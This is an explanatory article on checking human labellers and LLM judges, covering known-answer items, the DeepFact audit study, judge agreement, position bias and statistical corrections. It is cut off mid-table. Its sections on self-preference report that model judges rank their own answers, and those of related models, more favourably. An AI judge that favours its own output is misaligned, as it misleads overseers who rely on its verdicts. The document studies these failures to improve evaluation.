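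If human labellers agree very little, their labels should not be used to score a model judge. In the astronomy pilot for *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team labelled the same 90 items from paper abstracts and reached a kappa of 0.17. Two leading AI models reached 0.60 with each other, but without a dependable human standard, the researchers could not tell whether the models were right. They concluded that a future version needs fewer labels, criteria that people can check, and a minimum level of human agreement before anyone scores a judge against the human labels.

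### Testing raters with known answers

A **known-answer item** is an item whose correct label the project already has, hidden among the ordinary work. Scoring raters on these items is the most direct way to measure their accuracy. It works even with a single rater, unlike statistical models that infer accuracy from patterns of disagreement.

The easiest way to make a false item is to take a true one and add an error. The maker only has to confirm that the change made the item false, which takes much less work than checking an arbitrary claim. True items are harder to make because every part has to be correct, so makers tend to choose narrow claims that can be checked against a single source. The set needs both kinds, or a rater who rejects everything will get full marks. The items should also look like the rest of the rater's work and be about as difficult.

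Known-answer items take time that raters could spend on new labels, so projects have to decide how many to include. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post by engineers at the medical AI company Qure.ai, describes batches of 30 audio recordings in which 3 have known answers. The engineers wanted this check because with only three raters, they wrote, "a shared mistake is invisible".

Long-term raters may also learn the answers to test questions, so Appen's *Test Question Creation Interface*, a guide from a labelling platform, advises against using the same questions in several jobs. If a project must reuse them, the platform can hide some of the answers.

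A small set of known-answer items gives only a rough estimate. Suppose a rater gets 27 of 30 right, so the observed accuracy p is 0.9 and the number of items n is 30. A standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, with z = 1.96, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here the interval is (0.900 + 0.064 ± 0.125) / 1.128, or about 74% to 97%. The rater could be excellent or could be mislabeling a quarter of the items. Even a score of 30 out of 30 is compatible with an error rate of around 10%. With 270 right out of 300, the interval narrows to about 86% to 93%. At three known-answer items per batch and Qure.ai's limit of two batches a day, a rater needs five days to reach 30 items and fifty to reach 300.

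### The DeepFact experiment

Huang and colleagues used known-answer items to test specialists in their own fields. The test used "deep research" reports, which AI systems write after searching and combining many sources. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

The researchers recruited doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student had published as a first author on the relevant topic. The students wrote research questions, three AI systems produced reports on them, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set covers 15 reports, which implies there were only five students. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those important to its argument or flagged as doubtful by a model.

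About a quarter of the items had known answers, including 143 of the 621 claims in the final test set. Of those 143, 120 were false. The researchers made the false claims by altering real sentences. In one, they swapped two studies so that each was credited with the other's finding. In another, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they labelled 60.8% of the known-answer items correctly.

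The researchers then tried a procedure called **audit-then-score**. A model checks every claim and, wherever it disagrees with the current label, must submit a verdict with evidence. An auditor, in this case the specialist, compares the model's argument with the existing one and changes the label only if the model's is stronger. The researchers score the model after these corrections, so it does not lose marks for finding a mistake in the labels.

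The specialists did one round alone and three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger model. The hours below are the reported shares multiplied by a total of 400 hours, but the true total was somewhat higher and included work by the researchers' own staff.

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Approximate hours | Accuracy on known-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 262 | 60.8% |
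| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 84 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 31 | about 86% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 23 | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the first round. Auditing fewer disputes might have taken even less time, since a simulation in which experts audited a random three-quarters of them ended at 89.5%.

### What the 60.8% figure measures

The specialists mislabeled 56 of the 143 known-answer claims, or about 40%, but this is not a general error rate for expert labels because it depends heavily on the mix of items. Of these claims, 120 were false and 23 were true, so a person who rejected them all without reading them would have scored 84%. The specialists scored lower because they accepted many false claims. They must have accepted at least 33 of them, even if they also got every true claim wrong, and may have accepted as many as 56. Their specificity,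 the share of false claims they correctly rejected, was therefore between 53% and 73%.

Excluding the planted errors, the final labels marked 27% of the test claims in the reports as unsupported. If the specialists accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones, they would be right about 87% of the time on that mix, even though they would miss nearly half of the false claims.

The planted errors were also deliberately subtle, and they may have been harder or easier to spot than the mistakes AI systems make naturally. The researchers reduced this risk by basing the errors on faults they had seen in real reports. About a month after the audits, the specialists saw how each item had been made and confirmed 99.3% of the answers. The answer key is therefore unlikely to be badly wrong, although people who have just been told where an error is may be inclined to agree.

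The sample adds more uncertainty. Treating the 143 items as independent gives an interval of roughly 53% to 68% around the first score, but the uncertainty about experts in general is larger because there were so few specialists.

### Better judgement or deference to the model?

The rise to 90.9% could mean that experts judge well when they have two arguments to compare. It could also mean that they gave in to a model that was usually right. Huang and colleagues report how often the expert and the model were each correct before an audit, and how often the expert was correct afterwards. Their percentages match the totals for the first audit and convert to these counts:

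| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right at first | 64, all still right afterwards | 23, of which the expert kept 19 and switched to the wrong answer on 4 |
| Expert wrong at first | 40, of which the expert corrected 32 and kept 8 | 16, none corrected |

This is good evidence that the experts did not simply defer to the model. The model was right on 104 of the 143 items, so an expert who always accepted its verdict would have scored 73%, but the experts scored 80%. They switched in 80% of the disputes where the model was right and in 17% of those where it was wrong, which they could not have done without weighing the arguments or checking the sources. As a precaution against deference, the researchers did not tell the experts how good each model was, and warned them that both the model and the existing labels contained mistakes.

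The breakdown doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model's evidence. Experts also learned from the disputes which labels to recheck, and they might have made some of the 32 corrections after a second look alone. A comparison group that reconsidered the same claims without seeing the model's argument could have tested this, but the study had none.

Deference is harder to rule out in the later rounds, because the models improved. If the last model was right on about 90% of the known-answer items, experts who accepted everything it proposed would have scored about as well as experts who thought carefully. However, from the second audit onwards, the researchers asked experts for written reasons when they changed a label, which makes careless acceptance less likely.

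Auditing only disputed claims also leaves shared mistakes in place. In the first audit, the expert and the model were both wrong on 16 items, and none of those labels changed. Such a label can be reviewed again if a later model disagrees with it. Otherwise the error stays in the benchmark, and a model that repeats it is scored as correct. Checking a random sample of the undisputed claims would help find these errors.

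The 90.9% may also overstate the improvement on natural errors. A model with a search tool can catch swapped studies by looking them up, but it may be worse at noticing that a report has misunderstood a field. The study provides good evidence for having experts rule on specific objections, but weaker evidence that the resulting labels are 91% accurate.

### Expert and crowd errors in other fields

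The share of errors that raters miss varies widely between tasks. The first readings of mammograms mentioned earlier missed up to 12% of cancers, while the DeepFact specialists missed 28% to 47% of the planted errors. Neither range applies to experts in general, because some errors are much harder to see than others.

Raters also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct items. The researchers behind *M4FC* (2025), a multilingual fact-checking dataset, paid crowd workers to review its labels, with two workers judging each one. The researchers later went through the whole test set themselves and found that only 0.7% of the labels were wrong. That was close to the share that both workers had rejected, but far below the share that at least one had rejected. The workers had often flagged correct labels. (The researchers were checking their own dataset, so their count is not fully independent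 either.)

False alarms like these are a particular problem when errors are rare. Suppose 7 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a rater catches all 7 but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. The rater will reject about 57 labels, of which only one in eight is wrong. If a second rater is equally good and the two raters' false alarms are unrelated, the labels they both reject will include all 7 wrong ones and only two or three correct ones.

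## Testing a model judge before relying on it

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge instead. Before relying on one, an overseer needs to know how often it is wrong and which mistakes it tends to make. The overseer can compare its verdicts with trusted labels, or change something that should make no difference, such as the order of two answers, and check whether the verdict changes.

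### How a model judge works

A developer prompts the model with instructions and the material to grade. The model replies with a verdict in a set format, and a program extracts it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of the task. In **single-output grading**, the judge sees one answer and passes or fails it, or gives it a mark. In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparisons are useful for ranking systems, but the winning answer can still be wrong, so a chatbot that beats its predecessor in 70% of comparisons may be giving bad advice in most of them.

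In either form, the prompt can include a **rubric**, which is a list of criteria to check, or a **reference answer**, which the developer believes is correct. A reference answer helps most when the judge could not have solved the problem itself, because comparing an answer with the reference is easier than working it out. But if the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject correct answers.

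Developers usually reword a judge's instructions several times to improve its agreement with a set of labels. They should then test the final version on labels they haven't used yet, since some of the improvement may apply only to the items in the first set.

### Agreement with trusted labels

The common claim that model judges agree with people "over 80%" of the time comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which people chose the better of two chatbots' replies. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested such figures by running 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. They collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April of that year.

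MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons by human experts. JudgeBench supplied 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, labelled for correctness rather than preference. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one answer was known to be better. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with the experts ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The table shows kappa for five of the judges, with each one's rank among the 21.

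| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.88 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18th) | 0.29 (19th) | 0.62 (21st) |

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa near 0.5 to agreement by chance. That explains only a small part of it. The experts could call a comparison a tie, and the raw agreement figures leave out every comparison on which they did so. Kappa appears to include those comparisons. With three equally common answers, two raters would agree by chance a third of the time, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 should give a kappa of

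(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The reported kappa is 0.51, so chance correction accounts for about 8 points of the 34-point gap. Even if chance agreement were one half, it would account for only 15. Most of the rest presumably comes from the ties. On RewardBench, where the labels contain no ties, the same calculation with chance agreement of one half gives a kappa of 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to the reported 0.90.

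A kappa of 0.51 on MT-Bench implies that the judge matched the experts on about 67% of comparisons when ties are included. That is lower than 85%, but close to the rate at which experts agreed with each other. In a smaller sample of MT-Bench with ties included, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. A low kappa on this benchmark partly reflects how hard it is to tell when two replies are equally good.

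The changes in rank are more worrying for anyone choosing a judge from a leaderboard. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose 12. Part of this is noise. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 on average, but sampling error alone is about 0.03 either way for each kappa, and the study gives no confidence intervals. Noise can't explain the gap on JudgeBench between Llama's kappa of 0.28 and the best judge's 0.88, however. Recognising which reply people like and recognising which one is correct seem to be different skills, so an overseer should test a judge on the kind of question it will have to answer.

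The absolute figures may already be out of date, because newer models have come out since April. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the reasoning that several of the models normally do before answering. That probably hurt their performance most on mathematics and coding problems, where a judge may need to work out the solution. All the comparisons used a single prompt.

### Errors hidden by high accuracy

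To validate a model judge, Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order of the answers, repeating the runs and using at least two benchmarks. Their checklist leaves out sensitivity and specificity, which matter whenever a judge passes or fails individual answers.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 comments, and found roughly 450 invalid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or describe code that was not in the student's program.

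Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected the largest share of valid ones, about one in six.

An overseer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Take 1,000 comments with the same share of invalid ones, and a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%:

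| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 925 valid comments | 888 | 37 |
| 75 invalid comments | 56 | 19 |

The judge is right on 907 of 1,000 comments, so its accuracy is 90.7%. A program that passed every comment would score 92.5%. The judge also seems to estimate the share of valid feedback well, since it passes 94.4% of comments and 92.5% are valid. Kappa is 0.24, which suggests a problem but doesn't show which kind of mistake is causing it.

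The weakness becomes obvious when an overseer uses the judge to compare systems. Suppose a second model writes 1,000 comments, of which 700 are valid. The judge would pass 672 of the valid comments and 225 of the 300 invalid ones, for a pass rate of 89.7%. The second model produces four times as many invalid comments as the first, but its pass rate is less than five points lower. An overseer who knows the judge's error rates on both valid and invalid comments can correct the pass rates, but the correction can't show which of the passed comments are invalid.

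Errors in the human labels could make the judges look worse than they were. If the experts had wrongly marked 2% of the valid comments as invalid, about 19 of the 75 "invalid" comments in the example would really be valid, and the judge would have correctly passed nearly all of those. Its true specificity would then be about 32%, which is still poor. A more important limit is that Jain and colleagues studied one task, with models that are now at least a year old. Their figures are a good reason to measure specificity on other tasks, but an overseer can't use them to predict it.

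Measuring a judge's specificity, the share of invalid items it catches, precisely takes more invalid items than most test sets contain. In a random sample of 200 comments, about 15 would be invalid. If the judge caught 4 of those, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from 11% to 52%. If it caught 25 out of 100, the interval would run from 18% to 34%. An overseer can get more errors by planting them or by drawing extra items from weaker systems, as long as the judge's results on these errors resemble its results on natural ones.

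The test should also count unusable verdicts. In the Singapore study, about 9.7% of verdicts were missing or did not match the required format. A program that drops such verdicts or treats them as passes without reporting it can change a system's score by more than the difference the overseer wants to measure.

### Repeat runs, answer order and length

A judge should give the same verdict when it sees the same item again. Its consistency depends on the **temperature**, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0 but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1. In their own study, they used a temperature of 0 and ran each item three to five times. They also disabled caching, because a service might otherwise return a stored reply, making the judge look perfectly consistent.

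A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time a comparison was repeated in the same order. To detect this **position bias**, the overseer runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counts how often the preferred answer changes.

Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeat reliability in the study on MT-Bench, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99, but swapping the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts there and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had an alpha of 0.99 on MT-Bench, and swapping changed 12% of its verdicts there and 22% on JudgeBench. The best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were much steadier. Swapping changed under 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and only about 2% on JudgeBench.

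Most judges were more sensitive to answer order on the harder benchmark. The median share of changed verdicts rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 8% to 25%. Perhaps position affects a judge's verdict more when the better answer is harder to identify. If so, an easy test set will understate the judge's sensitivity to order.

(Norman and colleagues also give each judge a position-bias score, which they define as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half. By that definition, a judge that never declared ties could not score above half its share of changed verdicts. But Qwen's score of 0.192 is slightly above its full share of 0.189. Either ties affected the scores or the calculation differs from the definition, so the share of changed verdicts is the safer figure to use.)

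A common remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments and stops position from deciding the winner. It doesn't help the judge tell the two answers apart, so if many verdicts change with the order, many comparisons will end in ties.

Judges may also favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with much larger effects in studies from 2023. The result is encouraging, but a correlation can't separate length from quality. If the longer answers in a test set happen to be worse, a judge that favours longer answers could still produce a correlation near zero. A more direct test is to pad some answers with sentences that repeat what they already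 say and check whether their marks go up.

### Preference for its own output

**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models or people. It is difficult to measure because the judge's own answer might be better. A high rate of choosing its own answers is therefore weak evidence of self-preference until the overseer accounts for quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, tested whether model judges favour their own answers by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank other judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did. The bias remained after the researchers accounted for the order of the answers and each judge's general generosity, and removing the rubric did not weaken it. The researchers expected the bias to grow when they told the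 judges which model had written each answer, but it shrank by about 8%. Hiding the names is therefore unlikely to offer much protection.

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline to account for this. On items the judge got wrong, it compares how often the judge prefers its own answer with how often the judge prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model of about the same ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference, because a judge that simply can't solve the question should prefer the other model's wrong answers about as often as its own.

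Preference for model-written text can also put human work at a disadvantage. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between products or academic papers based on descriptions written by people or by language models. The models consistently favoured the model-written descriptions. These descriptions might have been better, so the choices alone do not establish a bias.

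Independent human grading helps to show whether a model judge is biased towards model-written work. If graders who don't know who wrote each version prefer the human one, a judge that keeps choosing the model's version is probably biased. This matters because models can still fall short of good human work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A company that relies on a biased judge could replace good human work with something worse.

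Using a judge other than the model being graded is a sensible precaution, but another model from the same developer may not be different enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave like them. Judges from different developers can also make the same mistakes, so the overseer still needs some items that people have graded without seeing any model's verdict.

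### Comparing the judge with a human labeller

Calderon and colleagues' **alternative annotator test** gives a clear rule for when a judge is good enough to replace a person, which none of the tests so far does. They assume no answer key exists, and ask whether the judge matches a group of human labellers about as well as one of its members does.

The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. With three labellers called Ana, Ben and Chloe, it works like this:

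1. Ana, Ben, Chloe and the judge each label the items.
2. The researcher sets Ana's labels aside. For each item, the judge's score is the share of the remaining people, Ben and Chloe, who gave the same label as the judge. Ana's score is the share who gave the same label as Ana.
3. The researcher calculates how often the judge's score is at least as high as Ana's, and how often Ana's is at least as high as the judge's. Items with equal scores count for both.
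4. The judge beats Ana if its figure is significantly higher than hers minus an allowance, called ε (epsilon), for the cost of human labour. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 with Ben set aside, then with Chloe, and corrects for having run several significance tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

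The size of the allowance, ε, can decide whether a judge passes. Suppose that on 100 items the judge and Ana score equally on 68, the judge scores higher on 12, and Ana scores higher on 20. The judge's figure is 0.80 and Ana's is 0.88. If the labellers are experts, the allowance is 0.20, so the judge has to beat 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68. Its lead is statistically significant (p is about 0.02), so it beats Ana even though she was closer to her colleagues more often. If the labellers are crowd workers, the allowance is 0.10, so the judge has to beat 0.78, and its lead of 0.02 is too small to be significant. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough considering how much cheaper it is, and a reader needs to know ε to interpret that result.

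Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, where agreeing with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other was not enough. Results also varied within datasets. Every model tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. An overseer should therefore run the test separately for each question the judge will answer.

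*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proves that, for categorical labels, a judge gets the best possible score on the test by always giving the human majority's answer. If the labellers share a misconception, a judge that repeats it will score well and one that answers correctly will score badly. A mediocre judge may also look good beside weak labellers. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how far the labellers agreed and what qualifications they had. In the DeepFact study, specialists working alone missed many planted errors, and this test would have rewarded a judge for missing the same ones.

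The original version suits projects in which the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it for projects that spread the work among many people. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement in the mixed group with agreement among people alone. The judge passes if adding its labels does not lower agreement by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough, and the judges passed in roughly half of the cases the researchers tried.

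### Questions with more than one reasonable rating

All these comparisons are harder to interpret when an item has several reasonable ratings, which Guerdan and colleagues call **rating indeterminacy**. For example, a rater deciding whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" defensible. Most projects require a **forced choice**, so the rater picks one, and the project combines several raters' choices into a single label that it treats as correct. The label then looks as definite as one for an obvious threat.

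Labels from people who were forced to choose one answer can lead an overseer to pick the worse judge. Suppose a test set has 60 comments with one right answer and 40 for which either "yes" or "no" is reasonable. Most people, when forced to choose, answer "no" on the 40 unclear comments, so "no" becomes the label. Judge A gets all 60 clear comments right but answers "yes" on the unclear ones, so it matches 60% of the labels. Judge B gets 12 of the clear comments wrong but answers "no" on the unclear ones, so it matches 88%. The overseer would choose B, although only B gave any unreasonable answers.

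Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by using five commercial models to rate toxicity in a well-known collection of online comments. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for indeterminacy. That figure comes from one task, and the gap will depend on how many items are unclear. Some overseers may want a judge to copy people's forced choices. If a website removes a comment whenever most moderators would, their habits on borderline comments are part of the target, and B really is the better judge.

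Where that isn't the aim, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. A simpler option is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" seem defensible. The project has to do this while collecting the labels, because forced choices alone don't show which raters were torn between two answers.

Projects that already have several forced choices per item can at least take into account how far the raters agreed on each item. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a study of model judges of software engineering work, groups items by this level of agreement and compares the judge with a held-out human rater within each group. A judge that matches 70% of the labels may be doing well on items where the held-out rater matches 65%, but it is doing badly on items where that rater matches 95%.

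## Correcting results for a judge's errors

A judge's pass rate equals the system's accuracy only if the judge makes no mistakes or its false passes and false rejections cancel out. An overseer with a calibration set, a set of answers that have both a verdict from the judge and a trusted label, can estimate the judge's errors and correct the pass rate. The corrected figure is usually better than the raw one, but it can be worse, and the correction requires more labels than people might expect.

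### From a pass rate to an accuracy

Let θ (theta) be the system's true accuracy and p the judge's pass rate. Correct answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge passes a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Incorrect answers make up the other 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

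Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the **Rogan–Gladen estimator**. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in an epidemiology journal in 1978 as a method for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The estimate is

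(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727

So the chatbot is right about 73% of the time, and the raw pass rate flatters it by seven points.

The same judge would underrate a very good chatbot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an imperfect judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. The pass rate equals the true accuracy θ only when θ is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 89% for this judge. A chatbot with 50% accuracy would get a pass rate of 67.5%, and one with 97% accuracy would get about 93%. A judge that gave the right figure for last year's system may therefore give the wrong one for this year's, even if the judge's error rates have not changed.

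The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called **Youden's J**. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. If a judge has the same error rates on two systems, the gap between their pass rates is J times the true gap in accuracy. With a J of 0.55, a real improvement of 10 points raises the pass rate by only 5.5 points. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing between judges because it does not depend on how many of the answers are correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order.

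### Small errors in, large errors out

Dividing by J restores the gaps that the judge shrank, but it also magnifies any mistake in the inputs. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 that passes 90% of the answers:

| Specificity | J | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.714 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.769 |

If an overseer knows the specificity only to within five points either way, the system's estimated accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 77%. Even five points is optimistic, because a test on 100 wrong answers can leave the specificity anywhere from 18% to 34%, as in the earlier example. The estimated accuracy could then be anywhere from 57% to 80%.

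The formula gives an impossible estimate, above 100%, when the pass rate is higher than the measured sensitivity. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), which measured how often language models recommend products or films that are missing from a shop's catalogue. A model judge checked each title, and Ravikumar compared 201 of its verdicts with human labels. After correction, the estimated rate of invented films was negative for three of the four models.

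The reported error rates suggest that the problem came from a single mistake by the judge, which rejected one of the 40 real films among the 43 labelled. That implies a false alarm rate of 2.5%. Three of the models had raw rates of 2.0% or less, so for them the formula attributed more false alarms to the judge than there were alarms. Ravikumar instead blames the labels, which included only three invented films. Ravikumar sensibly kept the raw rates as the main result.

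A confidence interval for the corrected accuracy therefore has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in its pass rate. For large samples, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of answers with only a verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. (For small samples, they add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more dependable.)

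Suppose the judge with the 80% pass rate graded 5,000 answers, and people labelled another 200, of which 145 were correct and 55 incorrect. An interval based on the pass rate alone would be 79% to 81%, which excludes the corrected estimate of about 73%. The proper interval is that estimate plus or minus about 8 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so having the judge grade another 50,000 answers would barely narrow the interval.

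Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 levels of true accuracy, with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The uncorrected confidence intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the few values where the judge's errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

A correct interval can still be wider than one computed without the judge. If the overseer had used only the 200 labels, the margin would have been about 6 points instead of 8. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats the labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least about 85% for the estimate to do better. Even at 90%, it does better only when the system's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two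 replies, and none was good enough, though a fairly small model was good enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate does worse than the labels alone because it uses them only to measure the judge. The labels also contain direct evidence about the system, since the share marked correct is itself an estimate of accuracy. **Prediction-powered inference** (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that share and uses the judge to adjust it:

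estimate = mean of trusted labels + (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the labelled items)

Suppose people mark 70% of a random sample as correct, and the judge passes 78% of the same sample and 80% of the large set. The corrected estimate for the large set is 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.72. The judge's pass rate is eight points too high on the sample and presumably too high by about as much on the large set, so the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The remaining two-point difference suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest.

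That hint isn't always worth taking at face value. If the judge is poor, the difference of two points may be mostly noise, and adding it makes the estimate worse. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. When the large set is much bigger than the labelled one, the weight that minimises the variance is approximately

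θ(1 − θ) × J / (p(1 − p))

For the judge in the running example, the weight is about 0.68, so the estimate becomes 0.70 + 0.68 × 0.02, or 0.714. As J falls towards 0, so does the weight, and the estimate approaches the one from the labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable as J approaches 0, because it divides by J.

The next table applies the formulas to one case, with a true accuracy of 72.7%, a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.60, 5,000 judged answers and 200 labels from a random sample.

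| Method | Margin of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 1 point, around the wrong value |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.2 points |
| The 200 labels alone | 6.2 points |
| PPI, weight of 1 | 5.3 points |
| PPI, best weight | 4.9 points |

This ranking of the two corrections holds generally. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for large samples of this kind. An overseer willing to accept a little bias can improve the estimate somewhat further. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% with items also grouped by the judge's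 confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the items being measured, or at least to have the same share of correct answers. Projects often break this rule because measuring specificity takes many wrong answers. Suppose the overseer builds a calibration set that is half correct and half incorrect. The judge passes 67.5% of it, and PPI with a weight of 1 gives 0.50 + (0.80 − 0.675) = 0.625, about ten percentage points below the true 0.727. Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.727, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen was the only method they compared that stayed unbiased when the calibration set was easier or harder than the test set.

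### Reusing one system's calibration set for another

If a judge's error rates don't depend on which system it is judging, an overseer could save money by measuring them on one system's answers and reusing them for every later system, with no new labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this idea on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key gives each system's true accuracy.

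The systems were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, small models from Google and Alibaba. The judges were two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge read a system's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions for calibration and tested on the rest. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both systems, to imitate a company that has labels for its current model but none for a challenger.

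Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly and Qwen answered 71.8%, a true gap of +0.048. The table gives each method's estimate of that gap, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
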